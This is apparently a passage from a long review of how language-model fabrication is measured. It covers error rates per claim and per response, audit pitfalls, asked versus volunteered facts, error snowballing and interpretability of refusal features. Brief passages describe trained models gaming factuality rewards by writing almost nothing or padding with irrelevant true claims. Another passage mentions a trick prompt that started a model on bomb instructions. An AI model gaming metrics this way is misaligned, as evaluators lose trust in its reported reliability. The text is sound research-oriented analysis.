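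OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning version, with browsing, made errors in under 1% of claims in each of five areas, including law and finance, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the published measure is the share of responses with any error, in conversations that earlier users had flagged as containing one. Error rates per claim and per response can differ greatly, so this result is not directly comparable with the GPT-5.2 figures.

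### From false claims to faulty responses

If 2% of a model's claims are false and each response contains 40 independent claims, about 55% of responses will have at least one false claim (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Errors are rarely independent, however, and the same error rate per claim can give different error rates per response. In 1,000 such responses, 800 of the 40,000 claims would be false. If each false claim were in a different response, 80% of the responses would contain a falsehood. If the false claims made up the whole of 20 responses, only 2% would.

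Real errors do cluster. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested MiMo-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, on LongFact. It made an average of 23.3 claims per response, and 84.7% of its claims were correct. If the errors were independent, about 2% of its responses would have contained no false claims, but 32% contained none. Differences in response length could explain some of this gap. We should also expect clustering if a model is much more accurate on some subjects than on others, as ChatGPT's results for famous and obscure people suggest.

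OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates per claim and per response for prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of claims, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For o3, the rates were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's two rates are so close partly because only the claim rate includes minor errors.

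A model that becomes more accurate per claim may improve very little per response if it also makes more claims. *GPT 5.5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. A reader relying on a whole document needs the error rate per response, while the rate per claim is more useful to someone looking up one detail.

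### Scoring well by saying less

The model could have raised the Renshaw biography's precision without knowing anything more about her. If it had written that her list appeared "in the early twentieth century" and left out the medal, all five checked claims would have been supported. Precision would have risen from 67% to 100%, and F1 at 8 from 57% to 77%. Recall at K penalizes a model for leaving claims out, but it gives a vague claim the same credit as an exact one.

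Leaving out the medal was right because the model had invented it. Brevity becomes a problem when the output also leaves out true information, so an audit should report the number of true claims as well as the precision.

Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they reproduced five published methods for training models to be more factual. One method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to three. Its precision was the highest of the six versions they compared, at 37% against 35% for the untrained model, but its F1 at 20 was only about 0.04, compared with the untrained model's 0.37. Another method, FactGRPO, rewarded any supported claim, so the model could also increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of its biographies.

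An audit also needs a rule for responses that make no claims. FActScore excludes refusals from the average. Amatya and colleagues give a response without claims a precision of zero. Excluding these responses would have raised FAITH's precision on a set of general factual prompts from 10% to 78%. Wang and colleagues count a long-form refusal with no claims as fully correct.

Wang and colleagues trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many responses and favors those that earn a higher reward. A long response earned one point if a judge found support for every claim, and zero otherwise. They made small deductions for garbled text and for giving little information. Qwen3-4B changed as follows on LongFact and FActScore prompts. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the precision.

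| Test | Stage | Claims per response | Precision | Responses with no false claim | True claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 5.0% | 4.8 |
| FActScore | After | 8.0 | 75.7% | 44.2% | 6.1 |
| LongFact | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 38.0% | 20.3 |
| LongFact | After | 14.7 | 97.3% | 73.0% | 14.3 |

On LongFact, false claims fell from about 2.3 per response to 0.4, but each response also contained six fewer true claims. The biographies improved more clearly, because the average number of true claims rose even though the total number of claims halved. For MiMo-7B, however, the average number of true claims in biographies fell from about 3.8 to 3.1, even though precision rose from 19% to 27%.

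The share of biographies with no false claim overstates Qwen3-4B's improvement. The trained model refused about 30% of the FActScore prompts. If those refusals contained no claims, they account for roughly 30 of the 44 percentage points in its score, and only about one in five of the biographies it wrote was free of falsehoods. That is still better than one in 20 before training. Refusing is often the honest response to a request about someone the model doesn't know, but readers can't tell from a single score whether the model has learned to refuse or to write accurate biographies.

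Wang and colleagues tried to counter the loss of detail by penalizing responses that made fewer claims than the original model's. The trained model then wrote more, but it was the least accurate of the versions they compared on all the long-form tests.

### Checking summaries against their source

When a model summarizes a document, the auditor can use that document as evidence instead of searching for it. For part of their training data, Wang and colleagues took web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a request about each one. Some requests were for a summary of the whole text or of one subject in it. The judge marked each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in no need of evidence. It had to quote a passage for every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict and could not use outside knowledge.

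The judge's instructions include a sample text which states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow. A response that calls bananas green contradicts the text. A response that calls bananas cheaper than apples is unsupported even if that is true, so a true addition to a summary still counts as an error.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues used FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long responses based on supplied documents. Qwen3-4B's precision rose from 84% to 93%, and the share of responses with no unsupported claims rose from 47% to 79%. Claims per response fell from 8.5 to 4.2, so supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. Some of the lost material may have been padding, but a summary that covers half as much could easily omit something important. Such losses are easier to measure when the source text is supplied. *Precise Information Control* covers tasks in which the response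 must include every claim in the input, so an evaluator can count how many appear.

### Where audits go wrong

Language models usually split text into claims faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. Only one claim misstated the original, although 13 others made no sense out of context. The splitting is less consistent. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half of the responses produced identical lists of claims both times.

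How finely the auditor divides a text also affects the score. "Born on 14 March 1871" can count as one claim or as two, a day and a year. If only the day is wrong, it scores zero out of one as a single claim and one out of two when split. *ElementCheck* (2026) tries to reduce this instability by checking the factual elements within each sentence, so there is less need to split the text fully into claims.

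A bigger problem is that most audits treat missing evidence like contrary evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked unsupported because a page omitted something it should have included if it were true, such as a film missing from an actress's page. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page.

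To measure how much the choice of evidence matters, Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Relying on Wikipedia also limits whom an audit can cover. FActScore includes only people with their own pages, so it would never include someone like Renshaw, although models invent most about obscure people. A web search covers more people, but it can't show whether her list won a medal if nobody kept a record. Under the broad definition of fabrication, a confident claim about the medal counts as fabrication whether or not it is true. An audit should report unsupported and contradicted claims separately, because some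 unsupported claims may be true even though the search found no evidence for them.

Judges make mistakes even when they have the right evidence. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If these rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two labelers agreed on only 78% of the claims. OpenAI likewise found 75% agreement between people and the automatic grader it used on ChatGPT prompts, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Evaluators can correct a score for known judge errors, but an uncorrected precision is only a rough estimate.

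These choices can affect results more than the differences evaluators want to measure. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the evidence source, the value of K and the judge each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did.

A fact-checker can judge every claim correctly and still miss that a text is misleading. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a flat list of separate fact-checks can't represent how a response orders and groups its facts. Suppose a profile reads: "In 1909 the museum discovered thefts from its collection. Renshaw left the museum that year." If both sentences are true, a claim-by-claim check would give the profile full marks, even though together they suggest that Renshaw was a thief.

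### Requested and volunteered claims in one score

Most audits don't record which claims the prompt asked for. If the user had asked when Renshaw's list appeared, the false date would be a provoked fabrication and the medal would still be a spontaneous one. The reply's precision would be 67% whether or not the user had asked for the date.

How much this matters depends on the prompts. FActScore's prompt, "Tell me a bio of", doesn't specify any facts, so the benchmark mostly measures details that the model volunteered, along with some that a biography is expected to include, such as a birth date. Real ChatGPT conversations contain both direct questions and open requests, so GPT-5's 4.5% error rate on prompts like these combines the two kinds of fabrication in unknown proportions.

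Labeling claims as relevant or irrelevant doesn't separate provoked fabrications from spontaneous ones. A medal is relevant to a biography even if nobody asked about it. Filtering out irrelevant claims can also hide spontaneous fabrications. If an answer wrongly put Newcastle on the River Wear in an irrelevant aside, a relevance filter would remove the error before anyone checked it. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5 carries this risk because the grader lists only claims relevant to the prompt. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps irrelevant claims as a separate group and gives them no credit, but the "irrelevant" label doesn't show which of them are false.

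Min and colleagues found that in all three systems, facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, which may bear on the difference. They suggest that biographies begin with facts that are common in the training text, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. They also conclude that short-answer tests may miss such errors.

The opening of a biography is also where particular facts are required by convention, while optional details tend to come later. Volunteered details might be less accurate because nobody asked for them, or only because they are more obscure. An audit can't distinguish these explanations using a claim's position in the text. An evaluator would have to turn the same claims into questions and check whether the model is more accurate when asked.

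## Experiments that compare asked and volunteered facts

To find out whether a model would have got a volunteered detail right if asked for it, researchers have to get the same fact from the same model both ways and compare the answers.

### One fact per question, or five

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models for each of 3,000 facts twice, once in a question of its own and once in a longer query that requested five facts about the same topic. They call the test SLAQ. The 16 models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and were all small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

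The 600 topics came from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from each article, and the researchers checked them by hand and found faults in about 2%. The long query about the Punic Wars, for example, covers when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones.

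For fact k, let S be 1 if the model answers the single question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let L be the same mark for that fact in the long answer. With N facts, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single-question accuracy | Sum of S ÷ N |
| Long-answer accuracy | Sum of L ÷ N |
| Alignment | Number of facts with S = L, ÷ N |
| Signed alignment | (Facts right both times − facts wrong both times) ÷ N |

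For example, a model might get three of the five facts right when asked about each separately. In the long answer, it might get only two of those three right and the rest wrong. Its accuracy is then 60% on single questions and 40% in the long answer. Alignment is 80%, because four of the five facts get the same mark both times, and signed alignment is 0.

Every model was more accurate on single questions except the two smallest, which got very few facts right either way. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for almost every model. Signed alignment ranged from −0.51 to −0.01, so every model got more facts wrong both times than right both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that this level of consistency is an intrinsic property of modern models and doesn't improve with size.

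The figures only weakly support that conclusion, because a weak model can score as consistent by being wrong both times. If alignment is 75% and signed alignment is −0.51, the model gets 12% of facts right both times and 63% wrong both times, so its average accuracy is near 25%. At that accuracy, two unrelated sets of marks would match about 63% of the time. If alignment is still 75% but signed alignment is −0.01, average accuracy is near 50%, and unrelated marks would match only half the time. An alignment of 75% therefore reflects much more consistency in the stronger model.

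In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall progressively worse.

But later questions may be harder, since a writer working through an encyclopedia article may begin with the basics. The study doesn't give single-question accuracy by position, so the averages are only indirect evidence. Most models got 30% to 50% of the single questions right. If the five positions were equally hard, accuracy on the first question asked alone would also be in that range, yet the models got 51% of first facts right in their long answers. Having four more questions to answer shouldn't make the first one easier, so the first questions were probably easier to begin with. However, a long query can give away part of an answer. In the Punic Wars example, the third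 question asks which powers fought, and the fourth mentions a Carthaginian general. Shuffling the five questions would separate difficulty from position.

The scoring also counts skipped facts in a long answer as errors. If models tend to leave out the fourth or fifth item, accuracy would fall without any extra fabrication.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The chance of a right answer rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but differences between topics would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being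 right. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance that the next answer is right is about 24%.

SLAQ's main limitation is that both versions request every fact, so every fabrication in it is provoked. The results suggest that bundling requests lowers accuracy somewhat, but they don't cover details that nobody requested.

### Overlap inside the models

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked at which internal components four small Qwen models used for each answer. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers set one component's output to zero at a time and recorded the effect on the correct token's score, the number from which the model works out that token's probability:

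importance = (normal score − score without the component) ÷ normal score

For each token, they collected the most important components until the set restored at least 90% of the normal score. They then compared the sets for the short and long answers. They studied 240 facts, half of which the model got right both ways and half only one way.

The short and long answers shared somewhat more components when both were right than when only one was. On average, 55% of the smaller set also appeared in the larger one when both were right, compared with 50% when only one was. Shared components made up 32% of the two sets combined, compared with 27%. A classifier using six similarity measures could tell the two groups of facts apart with 76% or 78% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing.

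Query length may have little to do with this result. When only one of the two answers is right, they contain different words, and producing different words probably requires partly different components. A useful control would compare two wordings of the same short question, one answered correctly and the other incorrectly. If the overlap dropped as much there, bundling the questions would not be the cause.

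### Larger models and admitted doubt

Nobody seems to have repeated SLAQ on current frontier models. The closest substitute is *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a slightly earlier benchmark run on models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *UNCLE* pairs about 4,000 long prompts with more than 20,000 short questions about people, companies, films, diseases and objects in space. The long prompts list the facts to include, such as a film's director, cast and running time, so these facts are also requested both times.

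Nine of the ten models were more accurate on single questions than in long answers, counting only facts they stated without expressing doubt. GPT-4 scored 84% on single questions and 77% in long answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap, at 87% against 75%. Lower accuracy in long answers is therefore not limited to very small models, though both of these models are now old.

A more recent test supports the same conclusion, but it concerns logic rather than recalled facts. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent across rewritten versions only 86.6% of the time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate but consistent only 60.3% of the time. Some drop is expected, because agreeing across several versions is a stricter standard than getting one right.

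Yang and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models admit what they don't know. They asked each model every short question five times and treated a fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong. They then measured the share of unknown facts for which the model expressed doubt:

unknown-to-uncertain rate = unknown facts stated with doubt ÷ all unknown facts

The prompts told the models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, but no model did so for more than 6% of its unknown facts, in either short or long answers. Eight of the ten models expressed uncertainty more often on single questions, but the rates were so low that the difference hardly matters.

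The researchers then trained two small models to admit ignorance, using only short questions or only long answers. In the table, "admits ignorance" is the unknown-to-uncertain rate, and "accuracy" covers only facts the models stated without expressing doubt.

| Model | Training | Admits ignorance, single questions | Admits ignorance, long answers | Accuracy, single questions | Accuracy, long answers |
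|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2% | 1% | 63% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Short questions | 39% | 13% | 69% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Long answers | 71% | 41% | 79% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 3% | 2% | 59% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Short questions | 46% | 11% | 70% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | Long answers | 58% | 38% | 70% | 53% |

If short and long answers had separate causes of error, training on one should help only that one. Training on short questions came fairly close to this. It made both models much readier to admit ignorance on single questions and more accurate on them, but had a much smaller effect on long answers. The results are only half of a double dissociation, however, because training on long answers also helped with single questions, and by more than training on short questions did.

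Neither kind of training clearly improved the accuracy of what the models stated confidently in long answers. Training on long answers made the models express doubt about many facts they knew, not only about facts they didn't know. The share of known facts that Llama stated correctly in its long answers fell from 82% to 58%.

### Turning volunteered claims into questions

*IUQ* instead starts from claims that the model chose to make. The model responds to an open prompt, such as a request for a biography, and splits its response into claims. It then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers them in a fresh session, without seeing its original response. For example, if the biography said that Renshaw studied in London, the model would have to answer where she studied.

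The model also estimates how far its new answers contradict the claim and the ones before it. If X is that estimate for one question, from 0 for no contradiction to 1 for complete contradiction, the faithfulness of a claim with n questions is:

F = 1 − (sum of X over the n questions) ÷ n

The researchers averaged this score over long responses about 50 people from FActScore and 50 topics from LongFact.

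| Model | Biographies | LongFact topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.68 | 0.91 |

All five models contradicted themselves more on biographies, probably because many of the people are obscure.

A biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, illustrates such contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates, a building called Arkangel Tower and two awards. All 11 claims were false. Repeating the request would not have reliably exposed the error about his profession, because three of the model's five biographies supported the claim that he was an architect. But when asked for Byrne's profession in a fresh session, the model called him a civil engineer twice and an architect once. It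 gave these answers contradiction scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.17.

The model was clearly unsure, but the example doesn't show that it knew the truth. None of its three answers mentioned cars. When asked directly, the model gave a provoked falsehood in place of the volunteered one in at least two of the three answers.

When asked about awards, the model again named architecture medals, although this session didn't include the biography. The false link between Byrne and architecture therefore wasn't merely a result of having already called him an architect. The award claim was completely invented but still got a faithfulness score of 0.72, because a person can win several medals and naming a different one is not much of a contradiction.

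The award question also assumes that Byrne won an award, whether in architecture or something else. Turning a volunteered detail into a question often adds such an assumption. For example, asking what color ink Renshaw used for her labels would suggest that a record exists, and might provoke a new fabrication. An evaluator can reduce this problem by first asking whether anything is known about the labels.

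*IUQ* measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its original claims, using the same model to generate the text, write the questions and identify contradictions. The study checks the original claims against Wikipedia but doesn't report how often the separate answers were correct, so we can't determine what share of volunteered falsehoods the model would have avoided if asked directly.

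### When one error leads to another

In the Byrne biography, the wrong profession seems to have led to the errors about the firm, the tower and the awards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described this process in early chatbots in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation for it. When shown its own mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could evidently reject many of these claims, but made them anyway after giving a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues therefore treat snowballing as a sign of semantic illusion, in which a model fails to use a fact that it can state under another wording.

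In snowballing, a model answers a user's question incorrectly and then volunteers false details to support its answer. These details count as spontaneous if the user didn't ask for an explanation, but the model would not have produced them without the provoked error.

Errors don't always spread, however. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted a mistake in the first sentence of biographies by GPT-4o, such as a false birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The planted mistakes lowered the first sentence's precision from 97% to 83%, but the next sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than usual, and the rest of the biography as a whole was very slightly more accurate. In the model's ordinary biographies, errors in adjacent claims were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), and the correlation disappeared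 for claims further apart.

These results are compatible with the Byrne case, because little else in a biography depends on whether Ford was born in 1942 or 1943, while almost everything depends on his profession. Replacing "actor" with "architect" would better test how far a central error spreads. GPT-4o also has a great deal of information about Ford, which may help it recover from a planted mistake.

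*IUQ* offers some indirect evidence about whether early errors in a text lead to later ones. Its method of flagging false claims can pass an early contradiction on to later claims, to account for snowballing. On the biographies, this raised the average chance of ranking a true claim above a false one only from 0.849 to 0.856. The improvement would probably be larger if early errors routinely led to later ones.

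*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found stronger links between neighboring errors. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times as likely in the version with 8 billion parameters. The link remained when Chakrabarti considered only responses containing both kinds of claim. This restriction excludes topics that the model gets entirely right or wrong, but it doesn't account for differences within a topic. For example, a paragraph about an obscure period of someone's life may contain several errors that don't cause one another.

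The larger model still makes fewer errors after both supported and unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one is unsupported falls from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. Chakrabarti calls errors that follow a supported claim "spontaneous", whether or not the user asked for the fact.

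An experiment in the same paper provides better evidence of causation. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's next-token probabilities, but only between an unsupported claim and the start of the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The method keeps the average disagreement between the two models fixed, to avoid replacing the weaker model's knowledge with the stronger one's. Even so, the stronger model influences which words come next, so some of the benefit could come from better guidance rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

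Tasks with exact answers allow a cleaner test. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) used tasks such as matrix multiplication, in which every part of a long output has one correct value. They altered earlier parts of the output to separate the effect of previous errors from that of length. Previous errors and greater length both made later errors more likely, though the harm from length had a limit. The tasks rely more on calculation or copying than on recalling facts about the world, so the results show that errors can spread but not how often they do so in a biography.

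Models can also carry errors from one reply to the next. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations and found that they repeated incorrect references from their first reply in later replies.

### Thirteen models on three tests

Another approach is to compare models instead of individual facts. If provoked and spontaneous fabrication have much in common, models that do badly on short questions should also do badly in longer text. *HalluLens* gave 13 models from 2024 three tests that allow this comparison.

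The first test had 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". The second had 250 requests for at least a paragraph, such as a description of a cyclone's effects on the island of Réunion. The third asked about invented things, including an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model failed an item on this test if it responded as though the thing existed.

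| Model | Wrong answers among attempted short questions | Unsupported claims in long answers | Invented items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 55% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51% | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78% | 47% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 61% | 86% |

Across all 13 models, the rankings on short questions have a correlation of 0.62 with those on long answers and also with those on invented items. The correlation between the rankings on long answers and invented items is 0.48. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models, and the true value behind a correlation of 0.62 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

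Some models rank very differently on the two tests. GPT-4o had the most accurate long answers but ranked tenth on invented items, while Llama 3.1 8B ranked second on invented items and tenth in long answers. Short-question scores are informative about longer text, but because of these differences they aren't a reliable substitute for testing it.

The short factual questions covered Wikipedia pages of every difficulty level, while the long factual prompts used only the easier half. This difference could weaken or strengthen the relationship. Several of the 13 models also belong to the same families, so they aren't fully independent.

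All 13 models refused a smaller share of the long requests than of the short questions. Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% of short questions but only 9% of long requests, and for Claude 3 Haiku the figures were 64% and 9%. The easier topics of the long requests probably explain some of this difference. Another likely reason is that a model answering a long request can write about something else when it lacks a particular fact, whereas with a short question it can often only guess or refuse.

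### When the model chooses its facts

That freedom could make longer text more accurate, because a model writing an open profile can keep to facts it has learned well. If so, volunteered claims should be false less often than answers to direct questions, even if a long text contains more falsehoods in total.

SLAQ and UNCLE can't test this idea because their long prompts specify the facts. HalluLens is a little more relevant, since its long prompts leave the model some choice. For ten of its 13 models, the share of unsupported claims in long answers was lower than the share of wrong answers among attempted short questions. The three exceptions, all versions of Llama 3.1, refused more than half of the short questions and so probably avoided many they would have got wrong. This pattern fits the free-choice hypothesis, but the easier topics in the long test could also explain it. So could the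 basic claims in long answers, which are too easy to serve as difficult short questions.

Zhao and colleagues found more direct support by asking GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The researchers suggest that the model uses its most reliable facts first and less certain ones when it has to write more, which they call "facts exhaustion".

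To test this explanation, they first checked whether the amount of preceding text mattered. They had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5% however long the first section was, so length alone probably did not cause the decline, at least in texts of a few hundred words.

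They then had GPT-4o write either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. Across the three pairs of parts they tried, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the text covered two parts. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. The improvement is small but fits facts exhaustion, since the model needs fewer facts about each part.

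The same experiments show how a user can take away the benefit of letting a model choose which facts to include, without requesting any extra facts. Renshaw's surviving record fills about two sentences, so a model asked for 500 words on her would have to repeat itself, pad with generalities or invent details. The invented details would be spontaneous, even though the length requirement helped to cause them.

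Free choice also helps only if the model has reliable facts and can identify them. Chakrabarti estimated the error rate at the start and end of biographies whose content the models could choose. For Qwen3 32B, 14% of claims were unsupported at the start and about 45% at the end. For Qwen3 0.6B, the rate was already 97% at the start. The larger model seems to begin with facts it can state reliably, or at least with easier ones, while the smallest has almost no reliable facts but still writes a biography. Llama 3.3 70B was also free to write little about Rory Byrne, but it produced 11 false claims.

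A text with a lower error rate per claim can still contain many falsehoods. In the experiment with planted mistakes, GPT-4o's unaltered biographies each contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 9% of these were wrong, which is typically five or six false claims per biography. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography would contain almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

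None of these studies compares the facts a model volunteers with those it leaves out. If a model limits a profile to facts it can reliably recall, it should answer questions about those facts more accurately than questions about equally obscure facts about the same person that it left out. Equal accuracy would mean that the model selects facts on some other basis, such as what biographies usually mention.

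## What internal signals and detectors show

Comparing what a model writes under different prompts can show whether volunteered details are false more or less often than answers, but not why. Provoked and spontaneous fabrication are truly dissociated only if they have different causes. Researchers who study patients infer causes from test scores and brain damage, whereas anyone with access to a language model's internals can record the activity behind every token and alter it to see how the output changes. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues made a start by comparing internal components, although both of their prompts requested every fact.

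### Features, probes and uncertainty estimators

A model stores its intermediate results for each token in lists of numbers called hidden states. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the list at each layer has 2,048 numbers.

A feature is a pattern in this activity that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as sports or first names. Researchers find features by training a second program to reproduce the model's activity using only a few patterns at a time from a large set. They name each pattern after the kinds of text in which it appears. They can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs to test whether it affects the output.

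A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state, for example whether the name the model is writing is invented. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights using examples with known labels. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state contains relevant information, though the model may not use it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) adds that a probe may be detecting only the wording of the question. A mention of 2025, for instance, suggests an event too recent for the model to know about.

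An uncertainty estimator is a formula that scores how unsure a model is. Some estimators use token probabilities. If a date's three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole date has a probability of 0.18. Others compare several replies to the same prompt. Ten different birthdays for Ida Renshaw would give a high uncertainty score, and ten identical ones would give a low score. Kim and colleagues found that such methods miss many confident errors, but they tested the methods only on questions.

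Researchers usually rate probes and estimators by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the true item gets the higher score more often than the false one.

### Declining as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism that stops Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, from making up answers. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which apologized and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the start of the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in user-assistant conversations on any subject, so declining is in effect the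 default, which Anthropic called counterintuitive. Features for unfamiliar names also promote declining.

When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, or in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features while asking about Jordan sometimes produced words that express doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

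The default can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Recognizing a name can therefore switch off the default even when the model doesn't know the requested fact.

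This is causal evidence, which most studies of fabrication don't have, but it is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

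### Does the check work in the middle of a text?

These results suggest how provoked and spontaneous fabrication could have different causes. The "can't answer" signal may depend on the model being asked a question and may be weaker partway through a long text. If so, a safeguard that catches many false answers would miss details the model volunteers.

Some of the evidence fits. Lindsey and colleagues traced the signal at the first token of a reply, where the model can either answer or apologize. When they gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it continued with "pickleball". The middle of a profile is a little like that fragment, because a sentence that begins "She was born in" needs a place or a date next, and an apology would not fit.

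But a profile is still part of a conversation, so the features that support the default may remain active. A similar signal can take effect after a reply has begun. In another example from the same paper, a trick prompt got the model to start giving bomb instructions, but it broke off at the next sentence with the word "However". The researchers traced that word to features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence. Refusing a dangerous request is different from admitting ignorance, but the example shows a model can stop itself partway through a reply.

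The Karpathy error doesn't help distinguish provoked from spontaneous fabrication either. If a familiar name switches off the default, it should do so whether the user asks for one of Karpathy's papers or for a profile of him in which the model mentions one unprompted.

Lindsey and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, because all their prompts about unknown facts were short. Researchers could test it by choosing a fact the model doesn't know and recording the "can't answer" features just before the model answers a direct question about it and just before the model gives that detail unasked in a profile. Strengthening the features just before the detail in the profile would show whether they can make the model leave it out.

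### Signals before the first word

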